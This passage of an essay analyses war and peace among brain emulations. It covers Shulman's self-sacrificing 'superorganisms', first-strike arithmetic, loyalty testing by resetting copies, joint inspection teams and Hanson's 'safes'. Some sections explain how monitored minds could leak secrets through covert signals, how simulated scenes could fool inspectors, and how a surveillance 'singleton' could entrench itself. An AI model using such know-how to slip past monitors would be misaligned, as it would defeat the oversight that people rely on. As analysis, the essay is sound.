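Shulman's main argument is about which emulations would come to make up the population. He defines a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks such groups would have a large economic advantage. A superorganism could save a worker's state at its most alert, load that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times on tasks under an hour. A worker who cared about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

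That advantage would make superorganisms dominant if wages were near subsistence. If ordinary emulations earn just enough to rent their hardware, a superorganism whose members earn 50% more can bid up the rent until the ordinary ones cannot afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could become most of the population in an unregulated market.

Shulman does not think this requires minds very different from ours. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. This is plausible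 for some people, and employers would only need to find a few of them to copy.

Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by a superorganism and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals have a very strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90% chance of death. The superorganism can rebuild its hardware and refill it with copies. Shulman argues that losing 90% of their number would be no worse for its members than their routine daily deletion and replacement.

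Since the first to strike always wins in this example, peace again requires the combined losses to be at least as large as the stake. Suppose self-concerned people count a 90% risk of death as a loss of 0.9, while a superorganism counts the same damage as 0.05. Two self-concerned powers can easily settle because their combined losses are 1.8, but two superorganisms can't because theirs are only 0.1. If a superorganism faces a self-concerned power, the combined losses are 0.95, which is just below the stake, so they can't settle either.

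These numbers are invented, and a small change to them gives a different result. If the self-concerned people value their lives above everything in dispute (a loss of 1.2), a settlement is possible, but it gives the superorganism at least 95% of the stake. A power that doesn't mind casualties might therefore get most of what it wants by threats. In that case, there could be less war than Shulman's example suggests, but a great deal of extortion.

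Human war already has a weaker version of this problem. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, observes that drones have begun to let combatants inflict harm without suffering it, because drone operators are far from the battlefield. But a state that uses drones still has a population that an enemy can threaten. Shulman's superorganism would be much harder to deter, because the deaths of its own population would hardly matter to it.

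In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson questions whether shared aims would be so stable. He doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from its other parts. If they can't, changes meant to make an emulation more productive might also change what it wants. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* thought this point alone would undermine Shulman's argument if it were true. The commenter also found Shulman's picture of unrestrained competition close to Cold War thinking and expected advanced beings to trade instead. Trade does give each side a reason to avoid war, but in Shulman's example the attacker gets everything its partner owned, so the trade would have to be very valuable to deter an attack.

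Willingness to die also doesn't determine what a superorganism would die for. Its members might all be copies of someone who hates war. Competition would select for productivity and acceptance of deletion, neither of which makes a mind aggressive. Shulman shows that one restraint on war, the fear of dying, could disappear from most of the population, but other restraints might remain.

### How quickly an attacker could recover

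The example depends on rapid regrowth. An economy reduced to 10% of its size must double about 3.3 times to recover, which takes about ten weeks if each doubling takes three weeks. The table shows how much longer recovery takes if retaliation does more damage.

| Share of the attacker's economy that survives | Doublings needed | Calendar time | Subjective time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 weeks | about 190 years |
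| 1% | 6.6 | 20 weeks | about 380 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 weeks | about 570 years |

The kilo-ems who did the rebuilding would experience those ten weeks as nearly two centuries. That might not matter to a superorganism devoted to a distant goal, but it would be a very long recovery for any government that judged its prospects in subjective time.

The ten-week figure also assumes that every part of the economy survives in the same proportion. If retaliation destroyed the computers but spared all the factories, the factories could at best replace the missing hardware in about three weeks, roughly the time the whole city would have taken to double. But an enemy that wanted to deter a superorganism would aim at the factories. If 10% of the inhabitants survived but only 1% of the factories, regrowth would take closer to 20 weeks. If the enemy destroyed every plant that made some essential part,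 growth might not restart until the survivors had built a new plant without the usual machines.

Shulman expects the attacker to rebuild with "the spoils of war". But a strike that completely destroyed the other side would leave little more than land, raw materials and the absence of a competitor. An attacker that wanted its rival's computers would do better to steal them.

A more serious problem is that the example has only two powers, whereas Hanson expects up to half a dozen large cities. While the attacker spent ten weeks getting back to its original size, each untouched city would grow tenfold. The attacker would remain a tenth of their size for as long as everyone grew at the same rate, and they would know it was willing to attack. A superorganism that cared only about its long-run aims would have good reason to avoid this. With several cities of similar size, Shulman's first strike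 seems likely to make the attacker lose out to the other cities, unless it could hit all of them at once.

Hidden backups would also make the strike less decisive, because the attacker would not have killed the victims for good. The victims would still lose nearly all of their power, since archived minds can do nothing until somebody runs them. If a hidden group of survivors restarted with 0.1% of the old city's economy while the attacker had 10%, and both grew at the same rate, the survivors would stay a hundred times smaller. Backups kept with an ally would be more useful, because the ally could run them and gain a workforce that knew the attacker well. Hidden weapons would be the best deterrent, because they could turn a 90% loss into a total one.

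That last difference matters far more to a superorganism than to its individual opponents. An increase in deaths from 90% to 100% raises a self-concerned person's already high risk of dying by a ninth, but it turns a superorganism's ten-week setback into the end of everything it was working for. Rivals could therefore still deter a superorganism, but only with weapons able to destroy its factories and archives as well as its people. Cities that feared superorganisms would want larger arsenals, which would make any war that still broke out worse.

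Hanson's view that emulations would fear the destruction of war, though they need not fear death, is compatible with Shulman's example. A superorganism might treat the loss of most of its copies as routine and still fear losing the hardware and archives it would use to replace them. How much it feared war would depend on how much of the hardware and archives a war could permanently destroy.

### Dense cities as targets

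Most emulations in Hanson's scenario live in a few dense cities, so a handful of successful attacks could destroy most of the world's computing hardware. Hardware packed that tightly would also have to shut down soon after its cooling failed, so an enemy might disable a large district by breaking its cooling pumps.

Whether this density invites a first strike or deters one depends mainly on where the weapons are. If each city keeps its missiles and their controllers inside its own boundaries, one strike can destroy both its people and its means of retaliation, so both sides gain by striking first. Density helps keep the peace if some of the weapons would survive, because an attacker has so much to lose in one place if the other side retaliates.

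Emulations could spread out their weapons fairly easily, because a weapons crew does not need to be close enough to the city for natural conversation. A signal takes about seven thousandths of a second to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, which a kilo-em would experience as a pause of about seven seconds. That is inconvenient but workable for giving orders, if the crisis leaves time for them. A city could also keep archives and a few small factories at remote sites, so that it could survive even a successful strike. Density alone therefore probably would not make physical attacks more tempting once cities had had time to prepare. The danger would be much greater in the first months after emulations arrived, when cities were growing quickly and few had built remote defences.

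Theft is harder to deter this way. A city that lost a tenth of its computers to hackers might not know who took them, and if it destroyed another city in reply, it would risk its own destruction over a limited loss. Remote weapons also need computers to control them. If an enemy could take over those computers before attacking, the weapons would offer no protection, and a few dense cities would again be very tempting targets.

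## The case for easier cooperation: tested loyalty, joint inspection and shared copies

Emulations would be easier than humans to steal and replace, but the same features would let rival cities check on each other in ways that human states cannot. Two enemies could copy their officials, let the copies examine secrets together and then erase the copies. No emulation exists, so the evidence that this would work is limited to argument and game theory. Each proposal addresses a particular cause of war in Fearon's account, so we can ask how much it would help.

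### Testing loyalty from a saved state

A human government can interview an officer, check her record and watch her behavior. A government of emulations could also save the officer's state and run thousands of copies through staged situations, such as a stranger offering a bribe or a superior giving an illegal order. Shulman would add exhaustive psychological tests and direct observation of the running software. If the copies passed, the testers would delete them and fill the posts with fresh copies of the saved state, which would have no memory of the tests.

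Work might still change a copy's values, so Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short period. Salamon said in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, that an emulation that begins to feel differently can "reboot from disk". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) A kilo-em that reset after every 12-hour shift would reset every 43 calendar seconds.

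Tests on this scale could give much better evidence than human vetting. If 3,000 copies go through varied temptations and none gives in, the testers can be about 95% confident that the rate of betrayal in such situations is below one in 1,000. But a city that employed a million copies would still have to allow for up to 1,000 traitors. And because copies of one saved state think alike, an argument that nobody thought to test could lead all of them to betray the city at once.

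The tests work only if the emulations can't recognize them. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An emulation in any unusual situation would then suspect a test, and he thinks this would make it especially loyal then. That suspicion could keep a guard from stealing when given the chance, but it could also lead an officer to obey an order to launch missiles because it looks like a drill.

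Loyalty testing mainly ensures that the people who act for a government do what it wants. Rogue officers could not start a war, and officials could not secretly break a treaty that their government meant to keep. But a rival would still have no reason to believe that the government meant to keep it, and a tested army would carry out the government's threats as reliably as its promises. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that peace between countries might become harder if governments could reliably stop their people from revolting against war. A ruler who gains personally from a war would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fight.

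### Inspectors who take nothing home

Inspectors who see enough of a rival's weapons to catch cheating usually also see enough to help plan an attack. Shulman's treaty inspection is meant to separate the two, and it would work like this:

1. Each city supplies copies of its own trusted people, who form a joint team.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. All of them can examine the same sensor feeds.
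3. The team observes and tests everyone the treaty covers, looking for violations.
4. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages are public, and too short to hide a code.
5. At regular intervals, the program returns every member to a saved state from before the inspection.

Each city then has to trust only its own copies and the machine they run on. It can let foreign inspectors in without fearing that they will use what they learn to attack it, except to punish a violation.

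The limit on messages matters because about 36 bits are enough to specify a 100-metre square anywhere on Earth. A spy who could send one freely chosen bit an hour could give away a missile site in a day and a half. Leaking the location would be much harder if the only permitted messages were "no violation" and an alarm. Each alarm would set off a public investigation, so a spy who raised them in a pattern would soon attract attention.

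Inspection eases the commitment problem because a city can sign a treaty without relying on its rival's word. The inspection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.1 of the stake by fighting. A peace that gives A 0.6 of the stake leaves B with 0.4, compared with 0.3 from war. But A might secretly build a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9. B could then expect nothing from fighting, so A could take everything. If c is the probability that A does this and B notices too late, peace is worth 0.4 × (1 − c) to B, which is better than war if c is below a quarter.

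Inspection has to be much better when each side would lose little in a war. If backups cut each side's losses to 0.01, B can expect 0.39 from fighting now and will prefer peace only if c is below about 3%.

Resets also have a drawback that Shulman does not discuss. A city that was nearly caught cheating can improve its methods, while the reset inspectors no longer remember how they nearly caught it. They could leave notes for their successors, though notes would give spies another way to pass on secrets. It would be safer to retrain the saved state now and then, using only public reports of past cheating.

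Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar inspector for privately owned computers. It would have full access, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. They add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A treaty could require owners to unlock any file on demand, but an inspector would still have to find the file.

### Proving strength in a safe

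Private information causes wars partly because a city often cannot prove its strength without weakening itself. Hanson proposed a way around this in *Bits Of Secrets*, and in his book he calls the device a *safe*. Two people each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computation. One copy tells the other everything relevant, and the other then chooses "yes" or "no". The computer erases both copies, and the originals hear only the answer. In Hanson's example, someone wants to persuade an associate to skip a party because an ex will be there, but doesn't want to reveal that the ex is in town.

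Some information would leak anyway. An offer to use a safe suggests that there is a secret important enough to justify it. The length of the conversation and traces of which files the copies looked at might also be clues. Hanson therefore recommends a fixed running time and a standard set of sources that the copies can consult unobserved. The speaker might also use the privacy of the safe to threaten the listener, so Hanson adds an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void.

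In the earlier case, A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, B puts it at 0.5, and losses of 0.1 each leave no room for a deal. Suppose B's estimate is lower because A has hidden missile sites. A can't simply reveal the sites, because B could then destroy them.

A's chief of staff and B's most trusted general each send a copy into a safe, along with a judge from a third city. The two governments have agreed to ask whether A's chance of winning is at least 0.7. A's copy explains where the missiles are and how they work. B's copy compares this with what it knows of B's own secret defences, and answers yes. B's government still doesn't know where the missiles are, but it is now willing to concede at least 0.8. If A's estimate stays at 0.75, any settlement between 0.65 and 0.8 leaves both sides better off than war.

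The cities could ask more questions. Each answer can halve the range of A's possible chances, so three answers narrow it to an eighth. That is less than the combined losses of 0.2, so the two sides can no longer disagree by enough to rule out a deal. With losses of 0.01 each, they would need six answers. But few generals could judge the odds that finely, and B's copy could also use six answers to reveal which of 64 districts held the missiles.

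B's copy has a reason to be honest as long as A remains free to fight. If the copy falsely answered "no" and B offered only 0.6, A would attack, and B could expect 0.15 from the war instead of 0.3 from a settlement that gave A 0.7. But B might take an honest "yes" as a warning, delay the talks and search for whatever A was hiding. A could prevent this by insisting that both sides sign binding terms for each answer before the safe runs, but B's copy would then gain by lying. The judge would have to give the answer instead, so both cities would need a judge they trusted.

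In theory, emulations might manage without a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give conditions under which parties with private information can reach an efficient outcome without one. Each party must be able to reveal its secrets conditionally, for example only to a rival that has committed not to exploit them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical. For emulations it would also be dangerous, because the nearest thing an emulation has to source code is a working copy of its mind, and revealing that would invite mind theft.

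### When near-copies choose alike

Two recent copies of the same person might need less proof that the other will cooperate, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld points out that philosophers' puzzles about playing against one's own replica could become real experiments. For example, someone could make 19 copies of an emulation and have all 20 play a donation game.

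Suppose that each of 20 copies can give up 10 units so that each of the other 19 receives 2. If they all give, each ends up 28 units ahead. A copy that considers only what its own choice causes will not give, because giving leaves it 10 units worse off whatever the others do. But a copy that knows the others are having almost the same thoughts may reason that if it gives, they probably will too. Let d be how much a copy's giving raises its estimate of the chance that any other copy gives. Its expected gain from giving is then 38d − 10 units, which is positive when d is above about 0.26. The value of d might well be that high for copies made a minute ago, but it might not be for copies that separated decades ago.

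Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Oesterheld expects emulations to take it more seriously than humans do, because it would come up in practice. Human twins are rare and often differ considerably by their mid-twenties, but most emulations would have many copies, including several recent ones. These copies would interact often, and he thinks they could plausibly learn quickly to use the correlation between their decisions to their advantage. But he also says that many of his arguments against its importance among humans apply to emulations, so it may matter little. Copies who work together every day would also have ordinary reasons to cooperate, such as reputation and contracts.

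If this reasoning worked between rival leaders, they would be less tempted to strike first in the hope that the other side would hold back. Two leaders who expected to choose alike would see only two possible outcomes, both attacking or both waiting, and waiting is better. But leaders of rival cities would usually have lived apart for a long time and know different secrets. One would often be stronger, so they would also face different choices. Similar thinking can also cause disputes, since two near-copies who both feel entitled to 60% of the stake will both demand it.

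### Wars between cities with no secrets

Suppose all this worked so well that rival cities knew everything about each other's forces and could bind themselves to any treaty. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks which causes of war would remain between advanced AI systems with these abilities. The piece is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* Clifton's analysis builds on Fearon's work and depends very little on what the parties are made of, so most of it also applies to emulations.

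Private information might disappear without any treaty if each city could prove its strength. The strongest city would offer proof because its rivals would then give way. Everyone would know that any city still keeping quiet was not the strongest, so the next strongest would gain by revealing its strength too, and so on down the list. This process, called "unraveling", can stop when proof would also expose a weakness, as with A's missile sites. Clifton's remedy, which is much like a safe, is to have copies inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires.

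Binding promises would remove the commitment problem. Each city could promise to disarm if the other had made the same promise. The cities could also bind themselves to accept the result of a lottery over a stake that can't be divided.

Clifton argues that each side might still commit to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to, another danger that Fearon assumed away. In the earlier example with odds of 0.6, the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A can either vow to accept no less than 0.65 or stay flexible, and B can either vow to accept no less than 0.45 for itself or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they split the stake in line with the odds.

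| | B vows to accept no less than 0.45 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A vows to accept no less than 0.65 | War: A expects 0.5, B expects 0.3 | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 |
| A stays flexible | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 |

A city that makes the vow gains 0.05 if its rival is flexible and loses 0.05 if its rival has made one too. Each city should therefore make the vow if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do the same. If both think that, both make the vow and they go to war, even though neither is hiding anything about its strength. Inspection helps only if it comes before the vows, and each side has a reason to make its vow first.

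Clifton suggests that cities could agree in advance on a second round of bargaining to use if their first demands clashed. They could also use a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the cities could promise to bargain exactly as they would have done, but to settle any clash by drawing lots, with each city's odds the same as in a war. As before, the lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The promise to bargain as before is the difficult part, because a vow is more attractive when it no longer risks a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the institute where Clifton and DiGiovanni did this work, warns that parties might lock in commitments that rule out such an arrangement.

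Full disclosure would also be little help against a city that did not mind fighting. Clifton's extreme cases are pure spite, where one side wants only to harm the other, and unforgivingness, where it would rather punish its rival forever than accept a second-best deal. He thinks these are unlikely, but milder versions still shrink the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. He notes that spite can spread when success depends on doing better than others, because harming a rival is then a gain. Clans competing for the same hardware would be in roughly that position.

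Partial success might be worse than none. Clifton points out that making commitments modestly more credible could encourage parties to carry out more threats, and so increase the total losses from conflict. Emulations might also be able to fight a destructive war well before they could inspect a rival's mind, and a city that paused to make itself transparent could fall behind. In that case, joint inspection would be least available in the first months after emulations arrived, when it might be most needed.

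### Who checks the machines?

All of these treaties depend on computers that neither side can corrupt. Anyone can read an open-source program, but the chip that runs it may contain a hidden circuit. A copy inside a safe also sees only what the computer shows it. Hanson's loyalty tests assume simulations that emulations cannot tell from reality, and a city with such simulations could show foreign inspectors an empty missile site that existed only in software. Better simulations would let a government trust its own staff more, but its rivals could put less trust in what their inspectors saw.

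To get around this, inspectors would need cameras and computers that their own side had built, on hardware that both sides had examined. That is possible but requires moving physical equipment, which is extremely slow for a kilo-em.

Bostrom and Shulman consider how two powers that distrust each other could trust a "treaty bot", an artificial mind that enforces an agreement between them. The two sides could build the bot together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one side could hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled side can't design a good enough bot, and Bostrom and Shulman think many treaties would need one with at least human-level intelligence.

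Emulations would partly solve this, because nobody has to design a human mind. The weaker city could contribute a copy of someone it had trusted for decades. It would still have to check that nobody had altered the copy or the program around it, but that is easier than designing a trustworthy mind. Joint inspection therefore seems workable between cities with similar technical skill, but much less so when one is far ahead.

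### Shared values or contracts

Shulman's design assumes that each government is made up of copies from a single superorganism. Hanson doubts that such groups would be large enough or united enough. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that evolution and human organizations have produced a lot of shared purpose on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more than the members of a family do, and the members of a firm share values more than the members of a nation do. He also argues that sharing values is different from coordinating actions. Two copies with identical aims can still leave a gate unguarded because each assumes the other is guarding it.

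Resetting everyone to one saved state would also lose useful skills. Copies that specialize in different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. Hanson adds that genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

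Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Cities would need property law anyway, to stop clans from stealing from one another, and applying it within a clan would cost little more. Hanson concedes that copies of one intensively trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilization.

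This argument is strong for life inside a city but weaker for war, because contracts depend on a court to enforce them and rival city-states have no court above them. Shulman's joint teams are meant for that situation, and they don't require the two cities to share values. Each side needs only a small group of people loyal to it, and Hanson agrees that loyalty works on that scale. His objection counts for more against a government made up only of one person's copies, which would have to choose between specialized officials whose values might drift and uniform officials who did each job less well.

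A city that did achieve such unity could be more dangerous to everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination at a lower level can undermine coordination at a higher one, as when firms form a cartel to resist a regulator. They also fear that individuals could be pressured into extreme loyalty to a faction, and that each faction's commitment would drive up the others'. Personal punishment would not deter people willing to die for their group, so the law would have to threaten the group's goals instead. Casualties might not deter such a group either, as Shulman's first-strike example showed.

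Unity does have one advantage for a rival, because a government that controls its own forces can keep the agreements it signs, while a divided one may make peace and then see a faction break it. Bostrom and Shulman also note that strong higher-level institutions can restrain the groups below them, so the order of events may matter a great deal. If cities set up joint inspection before intensely loyal groups take over, the inspectors could watch those groups form. If the groups take over first, they would negotiate the treaties themselves.

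### From inspection to a single world power

A team that can search every computer for banned weapons can also search for anything else, so two cities that had accepted such a team could add rules on copying or risky changes to minds. A third city could join by adding its own copies to the team. Shulman argues that scaling this up could combine many superorganisms into a *singleton*, a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world that can overcome any challenge.

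He thinks emulations would probably try to create one if they could. Competition at near-subsistence wages would push everyone to adopt any alteration that raised output, even one that risked driving them insane or changing their values. After enough of these alterations, the population might have lost everything earlier generations cared about. Emulations would also have to act before some of them settled in space, beyond the reach of any common authority.

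Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them. At one war per subjective century, kilo-ems would fight about 800 in a human lifetime of 80 years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace".

A singleton would end war between states, because no independent states would be left to fight. It could still face coups and civil wars, and creating it might cause a war. A city that expected a growing coalition to absorb it would have a reason to fight while it still could, unless the coalition could bind itself to respect the city's interests afterwards.

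Monitoring would also take a lot of hardware. Shulman suggests that each of the other residents might have one loyal copy watching them. If watchers ran at the same speed as the people they watched, they would take up half of all the hardware. Any city that escaped the system could use that hardware productively and outgrow the rest, so the system would be hard to sustain unless it covered nearly everyone. This supports Hanson's view that worldwide control would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Watchers who checked a random 1% of each resident's time would need far less hardware, but they would be less likely to catch a brief violation.

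If such a system worked, it might be impossible to remove. Human tyrannies weaken when a ruler dies, when heirs quarrel or when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. A singleton could restore its ruler from an archive and return its police to a saved state before they could develop doubts. Shulman says it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Salamon's talk lists totalitarianism and human extinction among the stable states the world could end up in. Bostrom and Shulman write that exact copies of committed minds could enforce minority rights, tyranny or the renunciation of war.

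They recommend that several parts of society jointly supervise any automated military or police force, and that nobody make too many permanent choices early on. The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with a lasting peace. A bad government can't use a treaty to rule forever if the treaty expires after a subjective century, but cities then have a reason to prepare for war before it does. Under a permanent treaty, the first authors decide how everyone after them will live.

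## Whether faster thought and communication calm a crisis or speed it up

Joint inspection takes time to set up, and two cities close to war might not have enough. Emulations would think and talk much faster than humans, which could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous.

The Cuban missile crisis suggests that faster communication helps. In October 1962, the American government took more than 12 hours to process a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency*, a history of the hotline that followed. A second message arrived before it had finished. But some fear that faster action would leave no time to stop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked how anyone could end a war "that's happening at superhuman speeds".

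The argument that speed calms a crisis and the argument that it hastens one conflict less than they seem to, because "speed" can mean the speed of thought, signals or weapons. Better hardware makes emulations think faster, but signals still can't travel faster than light, and they cover only about 200,000 kilometres a second in glass fibre. Engines, fuel and air resistance limit how fast missiles and repair crews can move, however quickly their commanders think.

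### Three weeks to think about a missile

The table shows how long some events would seem to last for a kilo-em and for an emulation running at a million times human speed, the top of the range in Hanson's cost estimate.

| Event | Calendar time | For a kilo-em | At a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flight between continents | 30 minutes | 500 hours, or three weeks | 57 years |
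| Inspector's flight to another continent | 10 hours | 14 months | 1,140 years |
| Signal through 10,000 km of fibre, one way | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| Signal to someone 15 km away and back, at the speed of light | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |

A kilo-em government that detected a missile launch on another continent would have about three weeks to think before the missile arrived. It could also question the other side. A message and its reply would take a tenth of a calendar second, so the two could complete 18,000 exchanges during the flight.

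The extra time would also let leaders wait for better evidence. Human leaders who fear losing their missiles on the ground have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. Suppose that radar can confirm or refute an alarm 15 minutes into the flight, and that launching in reply takes five minutes. Humans would have ten minutes to decide after hearing from the radar operators, which kilo-ems would experience as about a week.

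Scharre describes a false alarm of this kind. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even. But he distrusted the new system, five missiles made little sense as an opening attack, and the radar operators saw nothing, so he reported a malfunction. A kilo-em in his position would have had days to search the warning software for the fault.

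None of this helps much against an attack through software. A missile warning arrives long before the missile because light is much faster than a rocket, but malware travels through the cable as fast as any warning about it. The attackers can also think as fast as the defenders. If malware took 50 milliseconds to erase a district, it would finish before a protest could reach a city 10,000 kilometres away. Humans can telephone a suspected attacker and get an immediate answer, but kilo-ems that far apart would experience a 100-second wait for each reply. Between cities 100 kilometres apart, the wait would be only about one second.

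Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, quotes a definition by John Oneal that makes the comparison more exact. Time is short when the preferred action would take nearly all the available time or more. The smaller the ratio of available time to needed time, the more severe the crisis.

Suppose a government has 30 minutes to respond to a missile, and responding well takes 20 hours of discussion and five minutes of physical action. Humans would need 1,205 minutes, so their ratio of time available to time needed would be about 0.02. Kilo-ems, which think 1,000 times as fast as humans, would finish the discussion in 1.2 minutes and need 6.2 minutes in all, so their ratio would be nearly five. If the attackers were kilo-ems working in software, their attack would speed up as much as the defenders' discussion, and the ratio would be no better than for humans. It would be worse if the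 defenders had to consult a distant ally, because signals would not speed up.

Time pressure also affects judgement. Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used leaders' messages to test whether stress makes leaders pay more attention to time and to the immediate future. Paul reports that Holsti later compared 1914 with the Cuban crisis and found strong evidence that time pressure affects decisions more as a crisis intensifies. Emulations would react to stress as humans do, and three weeks of waiting for a missile might wear people down more than half an hour would. But emulations could sleep during the wait, or hand over to copies of themselves saved when rested.

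Faster thought would do less to relieve the pressure Paul studies, which comes from believing that a chance to act is closing over months or years. Before the 1991 war against Iraq, President George Bush reportedly rejected a slower strategy of containment because he did not think there was time for it politically. He expected support from allies and voters to fade, and thinking faster would not have kept them on his side. Rapid economic growth could give emulated cities similar reasons to hurry.

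### The telegraph and July 1914

The telegraph is a precedent for a large increase in the speed of diplomatic communication. It cut communication times from weeks or months to less than a day, and people later missed the time for reflection, according to Steury's (2004) review of *Under the Wire*, a history of the telegraph in diplomacy. In the book itself, Nickles (2003) argues that the faster pace of disputes invited more emotional decisions. He also found that public opinion often pushed governments towards war in these shorter crises.

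Slow communication seems to have had opposite effects in two of the crises Nickles studies. In June 1812, the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions that Americans most resented. The news took weeks to cross the Atlantic. In 1861, an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship, the *Trent*. There was still no working transatlantic cable, so both governments had weeks to calm down before the Americans released the men. A telegraph might have prevented the War of 1812 but made the *Trent* crisis more dangerous.

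Kilo-ems would have more time to reflect between messages, because they would think faster while messages travelled at the same speed. The telegraph had roughly the opposite effect, since it sped up messages but not thought. If Nickles is right about the telegraph, emulation should make diplomacy between distant cities calmer. But the public would also have three subjective weeks to get angry while a missile was in the air.

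The outbreak of the First World War is the best-known example of a war blamed on fast communication. CircleID's *Telegraph 1914 to Twitter 2014* (2014) attributes the failure of diplomacy largely to diplomats who could not cope with the volume and speed of telegrams. On 29 and 30 July, telegrams between the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar crossed in transit, adding to the confusion. Steury disagrees that speed was the problem, pointing out that Austria-Hungary took more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send its ultimatum to Serbia.

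The history of those weeks supports Steury. According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, leaders in Vienna delayed on purpose because many soldiers were on harvest leave and the French president was visiting Russia, where the two allies could have planned a joint response. They waited until he was about to sail home, then gave Serbia 48 hours to accept terms designed to be unacceptable. They and their German allies were willing to risk a European war. Crossed telegrams may have made the last days harder to manage, but faster communication would not have changed what Vienna's leaders wanted.

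The ultimatum also shows that governments can deliberately create time pressure. Thinking faster would not protect against this, because a rival could set a shorter deadline. A kilo-em would experience 48 subjective hours in less than three calendar minutes.

### What the hotline did

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between their leaders. Supporters hoped it would prevent accidental war and help limit or end a war that had started (Miller 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). The two governments chose written teletype over the telephone. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon 2017) reports that voice calls seemed more likely to lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslations. Even supporters of fast communication thought it wise to leave some time between messages.

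Researchers have ready access only to the hotline messages from the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. The two superpowers, which backed opposite sides, sent 20 messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line much as its designers had intended, to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who passed the information to Egypt.

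Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The Americans made no threat in their replies, but Miller recounts that Johnson ordered a fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. A Soviet intelligence officer was told to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but he had lunch with an American official too late to affect the crisis. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis and that it works less well when other diplomatic channels can't keep up.

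Leaders can also use faster communication to deceive each other faster. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted their first message before the war began, to buy time for the Arab states. If so, the message is an example of Fearon's problem of private information, which a hotline doesn't solve because it gives leaders no new reason to be honest.

*Call me maybe*, a summary of research by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, classified about 86% of the 1967 messages as crisis management and 5% as threats. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how the crisis would have gone without the line. The summary also describes failures to use such lines. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to contact them.

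The mismatch that Simon and Simon describe would be worse for emulations. In 1967, Johnson denied that American aircraft had joined the fighting and pointed out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean confirmed his denial. If a kilo-em leader had to send a drone on a one-hour flight to check such a claim, the answer would take six subjective weeks, and leaders could exchange thousands of accusations in that time.

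### Phones and violence inside states

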